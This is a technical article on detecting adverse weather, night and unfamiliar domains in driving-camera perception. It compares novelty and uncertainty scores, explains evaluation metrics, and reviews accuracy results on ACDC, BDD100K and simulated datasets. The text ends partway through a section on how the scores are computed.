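# Detecting adverse weather, night and unfamiliar places in driving perception

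## What should a warning score in a driving system warn of?

Automated cars and many driver-assistance systems rely on cameras. Neural networks use each camera image to describe the road, marking which patches are tarmac or pavement and where people and other vehicles are. The networks learn this from images that people have labelled, and the conditions and places in those images make up the training domain. The networks usually make more mistakes outside that domain, in fog, rain, snow or darkness or in a city that looks different. A car cannot count its mistakes on the road because nobody supplies the correct answers there, but it can compute a warning score, a number that should rise when the description of the road becomes untrustworthy. When the score passes a set level, the operating threshold, the system alerts the driver, slows down or stops relying on the camera.

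Rule-makers now require manufacturers to specify weather and light conditions. The UN adopted its first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The draft required manufacturers to describe the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work, including geographic limits, weather and lighting, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's note. In the United States, the road-safety regulator stepped up its investigation of Tesla's driving software in March 2026 after crashes in which the software failed to detect common road conditions that impaired the cameras' view, according to IT之家's *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026), a Chinese technology-news report.

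### What the networks deliver and how researchers grade it

Semantic segmentation labels every pixel of an image with a class such as road, car or person. Researchers grade it by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they count the pixels that both the network and the human labeller assigned to it, and divide by the number that either assigned to it. Suppose a person covers 100 pixels and the network labels 80 pixels as person, 60 of them correctly. The two areas together cover 120 pixels, so the intersection over union is 60/120, or 50%. The mIoU is the average over all classes. Each class has equal weight, so failing to detect pedestrians lowers the score as much as failing to detect the road, even if pedestrians cover far fewer pixels. Researchers usually sum the pixels over a whole test set before dividing, so the standard figure describes the set rather than any single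 image.

An object detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds. A box where there is no such object is a false positive, and an object left without a box is a false negative. A box counts as correct when its intersection over union with the true box reaches a chosen minimum, usually 0.5. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which studies runway detection from landing aircraft, raises the minimum to 0.7 because a landing system needs a more exact position. Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that have a correct box. Each box also has a confidence value, and the developer sets the threshold it must reach for the system to accept the box. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the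 curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. Researchers compute it for each class and then take the mean.

Both measures need the correct labels, so a car cannot compute them while driving. Engineers can use them beforehand to test how badly a network degrades in fog.

### Kinds of shift and kinds of uncertainty

A domain shift is a difference between the training domain and the conditions of use. Fog, darkness and foreign cities mostly cause covariate shift, in which images look different but the classes stay the same. The distribution of images, p(x), changes, while p(y|x), the probability that label y is correct given image x, does not. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Other causes it lists include a blurring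 camera, more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, and a car built for US roads and imported to Britain. Semantic shift occurs when images contain things for which the network has no class. If it has no class for horses, then whatever the lighting, it will give a horse on the road a wrong label or none.

A network cannot identify an unknown object correctly, so an alarm that detects unknown objects also detects errors. But the network often reads a night street correctly, so an alarm that detects night would often go off when there is no error. Most research on detecting unusual inputs, known as out-of-distribution detection, developed around unknown objects. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) criticized the field for testing its methods only on new classes and leaving out the milder covariate shifts that cause many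 real errors.

Uncertainty also has more than one source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from information missing from the image. For example, a pedestrian in a dark coat at the edge of the headlights may be so faint that nobody could tell them from a shadow, and more training images would not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training data, as when the pedestrian is clearly visible but too few of the training images showed people at night. Collecting night images reduces this second kind. Night driving tends to involve both kinds at once.

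In theory, a measure of epistemic uncertainty should identify an unfamiliar domain. Jaeger and colleagues tested this on image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture, by comparing a measure meant to capture epistemic uncertainty with one meant to capture aleatoric uncertainty. The aleatoric measure generally did better on ordinary test images, but the epistemic measure had no matching advantage under distribution shift. They found no grounds in their experiments for using these measures to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

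Uncertainty about a label is also different from unfamiliarity. A network may be uncertain whether a distant shape is a cyclist or a motorcyclist, even in an ordinary street. Conversely, a network may give little sign that an object is unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The network's internal features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. A standard distance score computed from those features ranked a dog as stranger than a familiar image about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

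It helps to distinguish novelty scores from uncertainty scores. A novelty score measures how much an input differs from the training images, regardless of the perception model's predictions. An uncertainty score is computed from those predictions and measures how unsure they are.

### How researchers grade a warning

Researchers test either kind of score by choosing one group of images that should raise the alarm and another that should not, then measuring how well the score separates them. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random image from the alarm group scores higher than a random image from the other group, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The curve plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold changes, so AUROC does not depend on any particular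 threshold.

A car needs a threshold, though, and FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95%) is closer to that situation. It is the share of the other group that triggers the alarm when the threshold is set so that 95% of the alarm group does. Lower is better. Some papers swap the groups. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023), for example, treats the familiar images as the positive group. Swapping leaves AUROC unchanged but alters FPR95, which then gives the share of unusual images that pass without an alarm when 95% of the familiar ones do.

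Calibration concerns the confidence values themselves: of all predictions with a stated confidence of 90%, about 90% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap. Researchers sort N predictions into bins by stated confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions there, and weight each difference by the number of predictions n_b in the bin:

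ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |share correct in b − average confidence in b|

A well-calibrated score can still fail to flag errors. A network that is right on 175 of 200 images and gives each one a confidence of 87.5% has an ECE of zero, but its AUROC for finding its own errors is only 0.5 because every image gets the same score. A score can also separate errors from correct predictions perfectly even when every percentage is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues therefore want researchers to treat ranking and calibration as separate tasks.

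### Unusual inputs or wrong predictions

Before computing AUROC or FPR95, a researcher has to choose which images should trigger an alarm. These can be all unusual inputs, which for a network trained on daytime images include every night image, or only the inputs on which the network's prediction is wrong.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a warning score should warn of wrong predictions. They call an input out-of-model-scope when the network gives a wrong answer on it, whether or not the input is unusual. This scope is specific to each network and changes with retraining, whereas the boundary of the training distribution depends only on the task and the dataset. A safety monitor exists to stop errors, they reason. Researchers adopted novelty as a proxy for error in the belief that a network works within its training distribution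 and fails outside it. If the correct labels are available for a test, there is no need to evaluate a monitor on novelty instead of error.

"Out of distribution" is also hard to define. Guérin and colleagues took test images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and brightened them in three steps. The network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Nothing in that series marks where an image leaves the distribution, and the network still classified four in five images correctly after the mildest step. Their cleanest definition calls a set of images out of distribution when accuracy on it falls below a limit the user picks, so it cannot be applied to a single image.

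Their accuracies also allow a rough estimate of how well novelty stands in for error. On an equal mix of original and brightened images, a detector that always recognised brightening would catch 76% of the network's errors at the mildest step, and 20% of its alarms would fall on an error. At the strongest step, it would catch 91% of the errors, and 62% of its alarms would fall on one. Novelty is therefore a passable substitute when the shift is destructive but a poor one when it is mild. This is a problem for weather, because drizzle and dusk are more common than whiteouts.

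In their main experiment, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three datasets of small images with nine kinds of unusual input. Three kinds came from unknown classes, three from brightness, blur and pixelation, and three from adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes meant to fool a network. With two network designs, this gave 54 scenarios. They then simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejects every unusual image and accepts every ordinary one, and counted the errors it would stop. Even with unknown classes, where every unusual image is an error by definition, it caught fewer than 93% of the errors in the median scenario. The errors it missed were ordinary images that the network had misclassified. Under brightness, blur and pixelation, the detector missed a larger share of errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

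They also compared six real monitors, and the ranking depended on whether the target was errors or novelty. A method called Outside-the-Box records the range of feature values in the training data and rejects anything outside it. It caught the largest share of errors by a clear margin, but the novelty results gave no sign of this.

These results come from small photographs with one label each, so the percentages do not transfer to streets in fog. But larger tests have also shown a gap between the two targets. Yang and colleagues assembled 31,807 photographs of objects outside the thousand classes of ImageNet, the standard large image collection, and tested detection methods on 13 networks. The simplest score is the network's confidence in its top answer. Another, Max-Logit, uses the network's highest raw output before it is converted to a percentage. Max-Logit was slightly better than confidence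 at spotting new classes (AUROC 0.805 against 0.798) but worse at spotting errors (0.841 against 0.869). Yang and colleagues found that its advantage came from ranking misread images of familiar classes as more trustworthy, not from marking the new objects as more suspicious. That improves the result on a novelty test, but on the road it would let errors through.

One of their cases resembles the effect of weather. After a photograph of an ostrich was zoomed in, the network still classified it as an ostrich with 98% confidence. ViM, a novelty detection method, ranked the original as more familiar than 99% of the pictures of unknown objects, but the zoomed version as more familiar than only 61.6% of them.

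Jaeger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using their preferred measure, the error rate among accepted images averaged over all possible thresholds. On wildlife-camera photographs under a shift, this rate was 7.1% with plain top-answer confidence and 17.0% with the Mahalanobis distance, a widely used measure of how far an image's features lie from those of the training data. Distance-based scores had their best results on entirely foreign images. No method they tested beat plain confidence across the range of realistic shifts.

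### The case for alarms on unfamiliar conditions

Safety engineers reply that confidence that a network is right comes from tests, which cover only certain conditions. Outside those conditions, nobody has evidence that the network is right, even when it is. Hodge and colleagues put the boundary at the operational design domain, beyond which one cannot assume that safety guarantees hold. *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors* (2023) uses the same idea to derive a requirement for the detector, which must filter out snowy images if the specified domain excludes snow. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes the surrounding system responsible for ensuring that the network receives only the kinds of input that developers considered. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) holds that a network's output no longer counts as reliable outside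 its domain. It proposes switching to a redundant branch with different training data or different sensors, or going into an emergency mode that ends the trip as soon as possible.

On this view, an alarm on a snowy street is not a false alarm, even if the network happened to interpret the street correctly. Similarly, a bridge's weight limit is justified even though overweight lorries usually get across.

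Some experimental evidence supports the reply, because the disturbance that impairs a network can also impair a monitor meant to detect its errors. Dario and colleagues trained a runway detector on synthetic images whose specification excludes bad weather, then added artificial fog to 2,212 test images. In the heaviest fog, the detector erred on about 29 images in 100. A novelty monitor that checks simple image properties such as brightness stopped 28 of those 29, while an error monitor that checks the detector's internal features stopped only 8.

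But the novelty monitor also rejected 67 of the 71 images that the detector had read correctly, while the feature monitor rejected 9. Dario and colleagues call this the precautionary principle and find it acceptable because such corruptions are rare in practice. That is reasonable for an aircraft that should not be making a camera landing in fog at all, but less so for a car in a northern winter, where an alarm on 95 images in 100 amounts to a decision not to drive. They concede that their monitors still reject too many images for use in a safety-critical system.

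The reply is also limited because it justifies an alarm only at the edge of the tested conditions. Once a manufacturer has tested a car at night and declared night driving part of its domain, darkness is no longer a reason for an alarm, but the car still misreads some night images, and a useful score has to find those images.

### A worked example with 200 images

Suppose a network misreads 5 of 100 clear daytime images and 20 of 100 night images. If a warning score gives every night image a 1 and every clear daytime image a 0, and the alarm goes off at 1, the alarm only separates night from day, which a clock could also do.

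| | Misread | Read correctly | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5 | 95 | no |
| Night | 20 | 80 | yes |

The score detects the shift perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0 and an FPR95 of zero. For failures, AUROC compares each of the 25 misread images with each of the 175 correct ones, which makes 4,375 pairs. The misread image has the higher score in 1,900 pairs (20 × 95). The scores are equal in 2,075 pairs (20 × 80 plus 5 × 95), which count half. The total is 2,937.5 out of 4,375, an AUROC of about 0.67. The alarm catches 20 of the 25 failures (80%), and 20 of its 100 alarms (20%) are for misread images. To catch 95% of the failures, the system would have to raise the alarm on every image, so FPR95 for failures is 100%.

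A score that detects failures perfectly would do badly on a benchmark for novelty. If it flags exactly the 25 misread images, its AUROC for telling night from day is 0.575, which is barely better than guessing.

The clock does better than random alarms. Alarms on 100 random images would be right 12.5% of the time, while the clock's are right 20% of the time. Among the images that pass without an alarm, the error rate drops from 12.5% to 5%. But the whole gain comes from the fact that the network makes more errors at night on average. Every night image gets the same score, so the score cannot be used to identify which 20 the network has misread.

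### Conditions, images and pixels

Whether a warning score tracks error depends on the level at which the two are compared. To compare them across whole conditions, researchers average the score over all fog images, all rain images and so on, and check whether it is higher where accuracy is lower. Datasets such as ACDC and BDD100K make this possible because they contain street images from different weather and times of day. With only a handful of conditions to compare, nearly any score that responds to darkness or haze has a fair chance of passing, and even a clock used as the score would pass easily. A shift in conditions also need not reduce accuracy, and *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing shift detectors because they ignore how much a shift affects a model's performance. Agreement between score and error across whole conditions can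 help a manufacturer decide where and when a car may drive.

For single images, the score has to separate the night images that the network misread from those it got right. *TrustLoRA* (2025) sets classifiers the same task of accepting correct predictions under covariate shift and rejecting wrong ones. The clock's AUROC within the night is 0.5. The pooled figure of 0.67 hides this because it mixes the difference between day and night with the differences among night images, and a published AUROC over mixed weather can hide it in the same way. Failure is harder to define in driving than in classification, because nearly every segmented street contains some wrong pixels. Somebody has to decide how many make a failure, for instance by setting a minimum mIoU per image, and that choice changes which images the score should catch. Dario and colleagues count an image as wrong if it contains a single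 false or missing box.

At the level of pixels and objects, the score has to locate the error. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) treats this as a trade-off in segmentation: the system withholds its prediction for pixels whose features lie far from the training data, so it makes fewer mistakes but covers less of the image. An average over the whole image is too coarse. A child who covers 300 pixels in an image of two million makes up 0.015% of it, and a network can miss the child entirely without visibly changing the average. Object detection has a further gap because a road user the network misses gets no box, and so has no confidence value that could be low.

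## How much does perception worsen in fog, rain, snow and darkness?

### What each condition does to the image

Fog consists of tiny water droplets that scatter light. They remove some of the light travelling from an object to the camera and add stray daylight from other directions, so distant things fade into an even grey. The usual formula for the brightness I of a pixel is

I = J · t + A · (1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

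Here J is the brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog, d is the distance in metres and β is the density of the fog. With β = 0.02, a car 50 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast. At 150 metres it keeps 5%, which is commonly used as the limit of visibility. Fog therefore obscures distant objects most, and these already cover few pixels.

Falling rain streaks small parts of the image, while drops on the lens or windscreen distort larger parts. A wet road also reflects brake lights and buildings. Falling snow hides things in much the same way as rain, but lying snow covers lane markings, kerbs and grass, so road and pavement look alike even when the air is clear.

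At night, too little light reaches the camera's sensor. Amplifying the weak signal also amplifies the noise, and lengthening the exposure blurs whatever moves. Headlights and street lamps cause glare and wash out their surroundings. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2020), in *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, consider night a harder problem than fog, partly because artificial lights illuminate a street so differently from the sun. Leta, Kyrkou and colleagues (2026), in *LiDSeg*, compared how each condition alters the separate channels of an image. The changes correlated strongly in fog, rain and snow (above 0.8) but only moderately at night (about 0.5), which makes night harder to correct with a simple adjustment per channel.

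### The ACDC dataset

ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, is a standard test of segmentation in real bad weather. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) recorded several days of driving in Switzerland, mostly in towns but also on motorways and in the countryside. They chose 4,006 images: 1,006 at night and 1,000 each in fog, rain and snow. Each recording has only one of the four conditions, so the foggy drives took place by day and without rain. They kept only stretches where the condition was intense, so ACDC tests severe conditions and largely leaves out drizzle and dusk.

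Professional annotators spent an average of 3.3 hours labelling each ACDC image by hand. They used the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, the standard collection of street images taken in clear daylight, so a network trained on Cityscapes can run on ACDC unchanged. The dataset has 1,600 training images, 406 validation images for tuning and 2,000 test images. Its makers withhold the test labels. The three sets come from separate areas, so a network cannot do well on the test by memorising streets.

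Each adverse image also has a partner that shows the same place in clear daylight. The team drove every route again in good weather and matched the two recordings by GPS position. If a network does worse on foggy images than on clear ones, the fog may be the cause, or the foggy images may show narrower streets with more cyclists. Comparing each foggy image with its clear partner keeps the street the same, so the weather is the main difference. The team recorded in Switzerland for a similar reason, since Cityscapes also comes from central Europe.

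The pairs are not perfectly matched, because traffic changes between drives and the two viewpoints differ slightly. The team also mounted the camera outside the windscreen at night and in clear weather but behind it in fog, rain and snow, so in most pairs only one image was taken through glass.

Unpaired comparisons, which use different scenes for each condition, can be misleading. In *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025) trained an object detector on ACDC images from all conditions and measured its average precision on each group. It scored 53.0% in fog, 47.0% in snow, 36.1% in rain, 32.3% in clear weather and 25.6% at night. Shapiro and colleagues call the fog scores unexpectedly high. Fog is unlikely to make cars easier to detect, so the foggy images probably show easier scenes than the clear group, which mixes streets from all the routes.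 Rankings of the four adverse conditions need the same caution, because the foggy and snowy images also show different streets.

### Accuracy by condition

Sakaridis and colleagues tested five segmentation networks trained only on Cityscapes. The table gives their mIoU in percent on the ACDC test images, with the average of the five added.

| Network | Rain | Fog | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
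| RefineNet | 52.6 | 46.4 | 43.3 | 29.0 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 50.0 | 45.7 | 42.0 | 25.0 |
| HRNet | 44.8 | 38.4 | 35.1 | 20.6 |
| DeepLabv2 | 44.5 | 33.5 | 40.2 | 30.1 |
| DANet | 41.5 | 34.7 | 33.3 | 19.1 |
| Average | 46.7 | 39.7 | 38.8 | 24.8 |

Night is the worst condition for every network, and rain is the mildest. Snow is slightly worse than fog on average, but DeepLabv2 does clearly worse in fog.

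All the losses are large. HRNet scores 80.4% on Cityscapes but 35.3% on ACDC as a whole. It ranks first of four networks when trained on ACDC, but second to last of five when trained on Cityscapes. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that such a powerful network learns the peculiarities of Cityscapes too closely. A high score in clear weather is therefore poor evidence of how well a network will do in bad weather.

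Weather probably explains only part of the loss. DeepLabv3+ scored 25.0% at night when trained on Cityscapes. When trained on ACDC's foggy images, with no night images, it scored 40.7% at night, and training on the rainy images gave 46.0%. Fog and darkness have little in common, so something else must explain part of the original loss. One possible cause is the camera, which differs between Cityscapes and ACDC.

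The mean over 19 classes also doesn't show which classes are most affected. At night, three of the five networks scored 0.1% on sky and none scored more than 6.6%, presumably because they were trained only on images with bright skies. RefineNet's mean score was 23.6 points lower at night than in rain, and sky alone accounts for about 5 of those points, although mislabelling the sky is seldom dangerous. In snow, no network scored above 4.1% on the class for grass and similar ground.

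The order of the conditions changes when only the scores for people are compared. All five networks did worst on people in fog, averaging 21%, against 34% at night, 38% in snow and 40% in rain. DeepLabv3+ still had its lowest score for people in fog after training on each condition separately, which Sakaridis and colleagues attribute to low contrast combined with few pixels on distant figures. The foggy images may also show people further away. Still, a developer concerned mainly with pedestrians would treat fog as worse than darkness, even though mIoU ranks darkness as worse. A warning score that closely follows mIoU could therefore give too little warning in fog.

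### How far newer networks have closed the gap

The direct remedy is to train on labelled images of bad weather. HRNet trained on all 1,600 ACDC training images scored 77.7% in rain, 76.3% in snow, 74.7% in fog and 65.3% at night. When trained on Cityscapes and ACDC together, the network scored 74.8% on ACDC and did no worse in clear weather, scoring 81.2% on Cityscapes. The first labelled images help most, as DeepLabv2 rose from 38.0% to 47.1% with 100 of them and the remaining 1,500 added another 8.2 points.

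Labels are expensive, so many researchers try to adapt a Cityscapes network with unlabelled ACDC images. In 2021 the best of eight such methods reached 45.7%, which was lower than the score achieved with 100 labels. Scores have since risen a great deal. Shapiro and colleagues list 70% for MIC and 72.6% for CoDA, two of the later methods. *ICM* (2026) still uses this set-up as its test.

The larger advance came from networks built on large, general-purpose image models. Shapiro and colleagues list test scores of 77.6% for REIN and 77.9% for VLTSeg. Neither trained on ACDC's bad-weather images, yet both scored higher than an HRNet trained on 1,600 labelled ones. These networks have about 300 million parameters, and the enormous photo collections used to train their underlying models very probably include fog, snow and night. Small networks have also improved. Leta and colleagues report that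 one version of LiDSeg, trained on ACDC, reached 75.07%, about the same as the much larger HRNet. Their networks have between 5 and 40 million parameters and run in real time on a computer suited to a vehicle.

Shapiro and colleagues also reported REIN's results on the validation images by condition. They first trained it on Cityscapes and ACDC's clear images, then added either ACDC's real bad-weather images or artificial ones made from the clear images.

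| Training images added | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 |
| Artificial bad weather | 81.7 | 83.4 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 60.5 |
| Real bad weather | 78.8 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 |

Each condition has only about 100 validation images, so differences of a point or two mean little. Still, REIN, trained without labelled bad-weather images, did as well in rain as in clear weather and nearly as well in snow. The gap that looked large in 2021 has mostly closed in daytime, though the high fog score again suggests that those scenes were easy.

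At night, REIN still scored 21 points below its clear-weather result, and training on 400 real labelled night images recovered only about 4 of those points. Perhaps 400 images are too few, or the images may lack some of the information the network needs.

Another approach changes the network's input. *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations* (2025) describes five kinds of network trained only on Cityscapes, with input that emphasises contrasts and suppresses areas with little information. This helped in fog and snow but made little difference in rain. The method can only emphasise contrasts that the camera recorded.

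### Regions nobody can make out

ACDC's annotators labelled each bad-weather image in two stages to identify its uncertain regions. In the first stage, they saw only that image and labelled only the parts whose class was beyond doubt. In the second, they also had the matching clear image and the video that the bad-weather image came from. These often showed what a dark or snow-covered patch really was, and the annotators filled in or corrected the labels. A mask records every pixel whose label changed between the stages, and the ACDC paper calls these uncertain regions "invalid".

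About 85% of all pixels kept their first label. Another 7.5% got a label only with the help of the extra material, and the remaining 7.5% never got one, so they are excluded from training and testing. Some of these unlabeled pixels might have been recoverable, since annotators had only 20 minutes per image for the second stage and prioritized road users and distant or unclear objects.

A good network should be unsure in the uncertain regions and confident elsewhere, but ordinary intersection over union takes no account of confidence. In their 2020 work on night images, Sakaridis and colleagues therefore introduced an uncertainty-aware version, UIoU. The network may refuse to label a pixel, and does so when its confidence is below a threshold. For each class,

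UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

- TP (true positives) counts pixels of the class that the network labelled correctly.
- FP (false positives) counts pixels that it wrongly gave to the class.
- FN (false negatives) counts pixels of the class that it gave to some other class.
- TI (true invalids) counts pixels of the class that it refused to label and that lie in an uncertain region.
- FI (false invalids) counts pixels of the class that it refused to label although they were clear.

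UIoU counts a justified refusal to label the same as a correct label, and an unjustified refusal the same as a wrong label. If the network labels everything, UIoU equals ordinary IoU.

The person in the earlier example covers 100 pixels, 60 of them labelled correctly, and the ordinary intersection over union is 60/120, or 50%. If 30 of the 40 missed pixels belong to a dark coat that nobody could make out, and the network leaves those 30 unlabelled, UIoU is (60 + 30)/120, or 75%. If it also leaves unlabelled 10 clear pixels that it would have labelled correctly, UIoU drops to (50 + 30)/120, or 67%.

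For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues compute UIoU at many thresholds between 0 and 1 and average the results. They tried three kinds of confidence. One was a constant 100%, so that the network never refuses and the result is plain mIoU. Another was the network's own confidence in its top class. The last was a perfect answer taken from the mask itself, so that the network refuses exactly the uncertain regions. These are the results for DeepLabv3+, trained separately on each condition:

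| Confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 100% | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| Network's own | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 |
| Perfect mask | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 |

Using the network's own confidence gave worse results than using a constant confidence in every condition. Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that the network's value is a poor substitute for real confidence. A network they trained to recognise the masked regions also scored lower than constant confidence, at 52.0% against 53.0%.

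The conclusion is somewhat harsher than the evidence supports. A pixel labelled correctly with 70% confidence counts as an unjustified refusal at every threshold above 70%, while a network that always reports 100% confidence is never penalised this way. Averaging over thresholds therefore penalises moderate confidence even when it is well calibrated. A confidence score could rank clear pixels above unclear ones quite well and still do worse than a constant 100%.

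The perfect mask gives a rough estimate of how much of the loss comes from missing information. It raises the score by 7.9 points at night, 4.4 in fog, and 1.5 each in rain and snow. Night trails rain by 14.3 points with constant confidence and by 7.9 with the perfect mask. For the two other networks in the comparison, the gap shrinks from 14.2 to 6.8 points (RefineNet) and from 12.2 to 4.4 (DeepLabv2). About half of the gap between night and rain therefore comes from places where a careful person with only the night image could not name the class with certainty.

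This part of the uncertainty is aleatoric, so more training data cannot remove it. A network trained on night images can learn that the black area above the roofs is usually sky, and DeepLabv3+ scored 84% on night sky after such training. But training cannot reveal whether someone is standing in a particular unlit doorway.

Much of what darkness hides is background, while fog more often hides people. At night, the perfect mask adds 14 points for sky and 17 for vegetation but only 3 for people. In fog, it adds 10 for people.

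Even with the perfect mask, DeepLabv3+ scores only 67.1% at night. Most of the remaining errors are in areas that annotators could identify without help, so the image contained enough information to label them correctly. Better training can reduce these errors, and a warning score has at least some chance of detecting them.

### BDD100K and detection at night

BDD100K contains 100,000 driving images recorded in the United States, with labels for ten tasks, and covers many kinds of weather and times of day. Around 40% of the images in its object-detection set show night scenes, so it is well suited to studying detection in the dark.

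BDD100K is much less useful for segmentation. Sakaridis and colleagues checked its 10,000 segmentation images by hand and found 345 taken at night, 765 in snow, 213 in rain and 23 in fog, so any segmentation result for "BDD100K fog" is based on very few images. They also consider the labels on these images unreliable, because the annotators treated them like clear images and had no second view of the scene to consult. A network's correct prediction in a dark area can therefore be scored as an error if the annotator mislabelled it.

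In *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Xu (2025) used the detection set to measure the effect of the shift from day to night. Xu trained a small detector, YOLOv5s, five times on 40,000 images, each time with a larger share of night images, and tested it only on night images. In a second series, Xu added artificial night images made by CycleGAN, a network that makes daytime photographs look like night ones. The figures are mean average precision in percent, at the usual minimum overlap.

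| Night images among the 40,000 | Real images only | With artificial night images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8 | 37.9 |
| 5,000 | 41.9 | 44.3 |
| 10,000 | 43.4 | 45.5 |
| 15,000 | 44.1 | 45.4 |
| 20,000 | 45.5 | 45.7 |

A detector trained only on daytime images scores 13.7 points lower than one trained on an even mix of day and night images. Adding the first 5,000 night images recovers 10.1 of those points, and the next 15,000 recover only 3.6. As with ACDC's labels, a modest number of images from the new condition removes most of the avoidable loss, and further images help less and less. Artificial night images help a detector that has no real ones, though training CycleGAN to make them took 4,386 real night images. Once half the training images are real night scenes, the artificial ones add almost nothing.

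Xu trained for only 20 rounds with one random seed, so the smaller differences may be chance. The tests also contain no daytime images, so 45.5% may be close to the detector's daytime score or far below it. A car runs its detector at a single confidence threshold, where a loss of accuracy can mean that some pedestrians get no box.

Xu also tested statistically whether the training images and the night images come from the same distribution. The p-value was 0.03 for the daytime images alone and 0.15 after adding the artificial ones, so the measured difference weakened as accuracy improved. Visual difference and error therefore agreed across whole training sets, but this comparison doesn't show that they agree for single images.

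### Weather by degrees

ACDC and BDD100K sort images into categories, so fog with 50 metres of visibility gets the same label as fog with 300. Neither dataset can therefore show whether errors build up gradually as fog thickens or appear suddenly at some point. This matters for choosing an operating threshold, which has to be set at a particular level of visibility.

One solution is to add computed weather to real photographs. Foggy Cityscapes does this with the fog formula given above, at β = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02, which correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. The street, traffic and labels stay the same, which is impossible with two real drives. Leta and colleagues found that in the densest fog, a small network, BiSeNetV2, fell from 69.1% to 54.2% and another, DDRNet, from 77.8% to 56.1%. Their own networks, which were trained on such fog, lost only 2.5 to 2.8 points.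 HRNet lost 42 points between Cityscapes and ACDC's real fog. This is a loose comparison because the networks differ, but it fits the suspicion that real fog comes with other changes that the formula leaves out.

*CD-Buffer* (2026) applies the same idea to detection, with fog at visibilities of 150, 75 and 50 metres and rain at 75, 100 and 200 millimetres an hour. The steps are regular, but even the lightest rain is a cloudburst, and all the levels are more severe than ordinary bad weather.

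SHIFT and MUAD, both from 2022, simulate the whole street scene. SHIFT was made with CARLA, an open driving simulator, and varies cloud, rain, fog, time of day and traffic density. Conditions stay fixed in some sequences and change gradually in others, so researchers can track error and warning score together as fog sets in. MUAD has 10,413 simulated images and is designed for testing uncertainty. It has separate test sets for mild and severe weather, with and without objects absent from the network's training data, so researchers can check whether an alarm responds to the weather or to the unknown object.

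A simulator also supplies the correct label for every pixel, even where darkness or fog hides the scene completely. It can replay one drive in several kinds of weather with every car and pedestrian in the same position, as Shapiro and colleagues did in CARLA. They say such matching is practically impossible with real sensors.

The main weakness of simulated images is that they look unrealistic. The CARLA simulator has no built-in snow, and Shapiro and colleagues found its images unconvincing enough to need further processing. In their detection tests on ACDC, adding raw CARLA images to the training set gave an average precision of 29.9%, while simple edits to real photographs, such as blurring and colour shifts, gave 32.5%. A novelty score may respond as much to the artificial look of a simulated street as to its fog. Simulated sets are therefore better for measuring how error and novelty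 score change as one condition worsens than for predicting how many errors a car will make on a real road.

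## How are novelty and uncertainty scores computed?

A segmentation network's encoder, which usually contains most of the layers, turns an image into a grid of feature vectors. Each vector is a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers that describe what is at that place in the image. The last layer turns each vector into one raw output, or logit, per class. A formula called softmax converts the logits into probabilities, and each pixel gets the label of its most probable class. Warning scores differ mainly in which of these numbers they use. Some are computed directly from the image, without the perception network.

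### Probabilities, entropy and energy

If f_k is the logit for class k, the probability of that class is

p_k = e^(f_k) / Σ_j e^(f_j)

The maximum softmax probability is the highest probability the network assigns to any class, and it serves as the network's confidence in its top answer. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) uses it to detect both errors and unfamiliar images, but calls the raw percentage misleading in isolation. Researchers subtract the confidence from 1 to get a score that rises with uncertainty.

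Entropy uses all the probabilities:

H = −Σ_k p_k ln p_k

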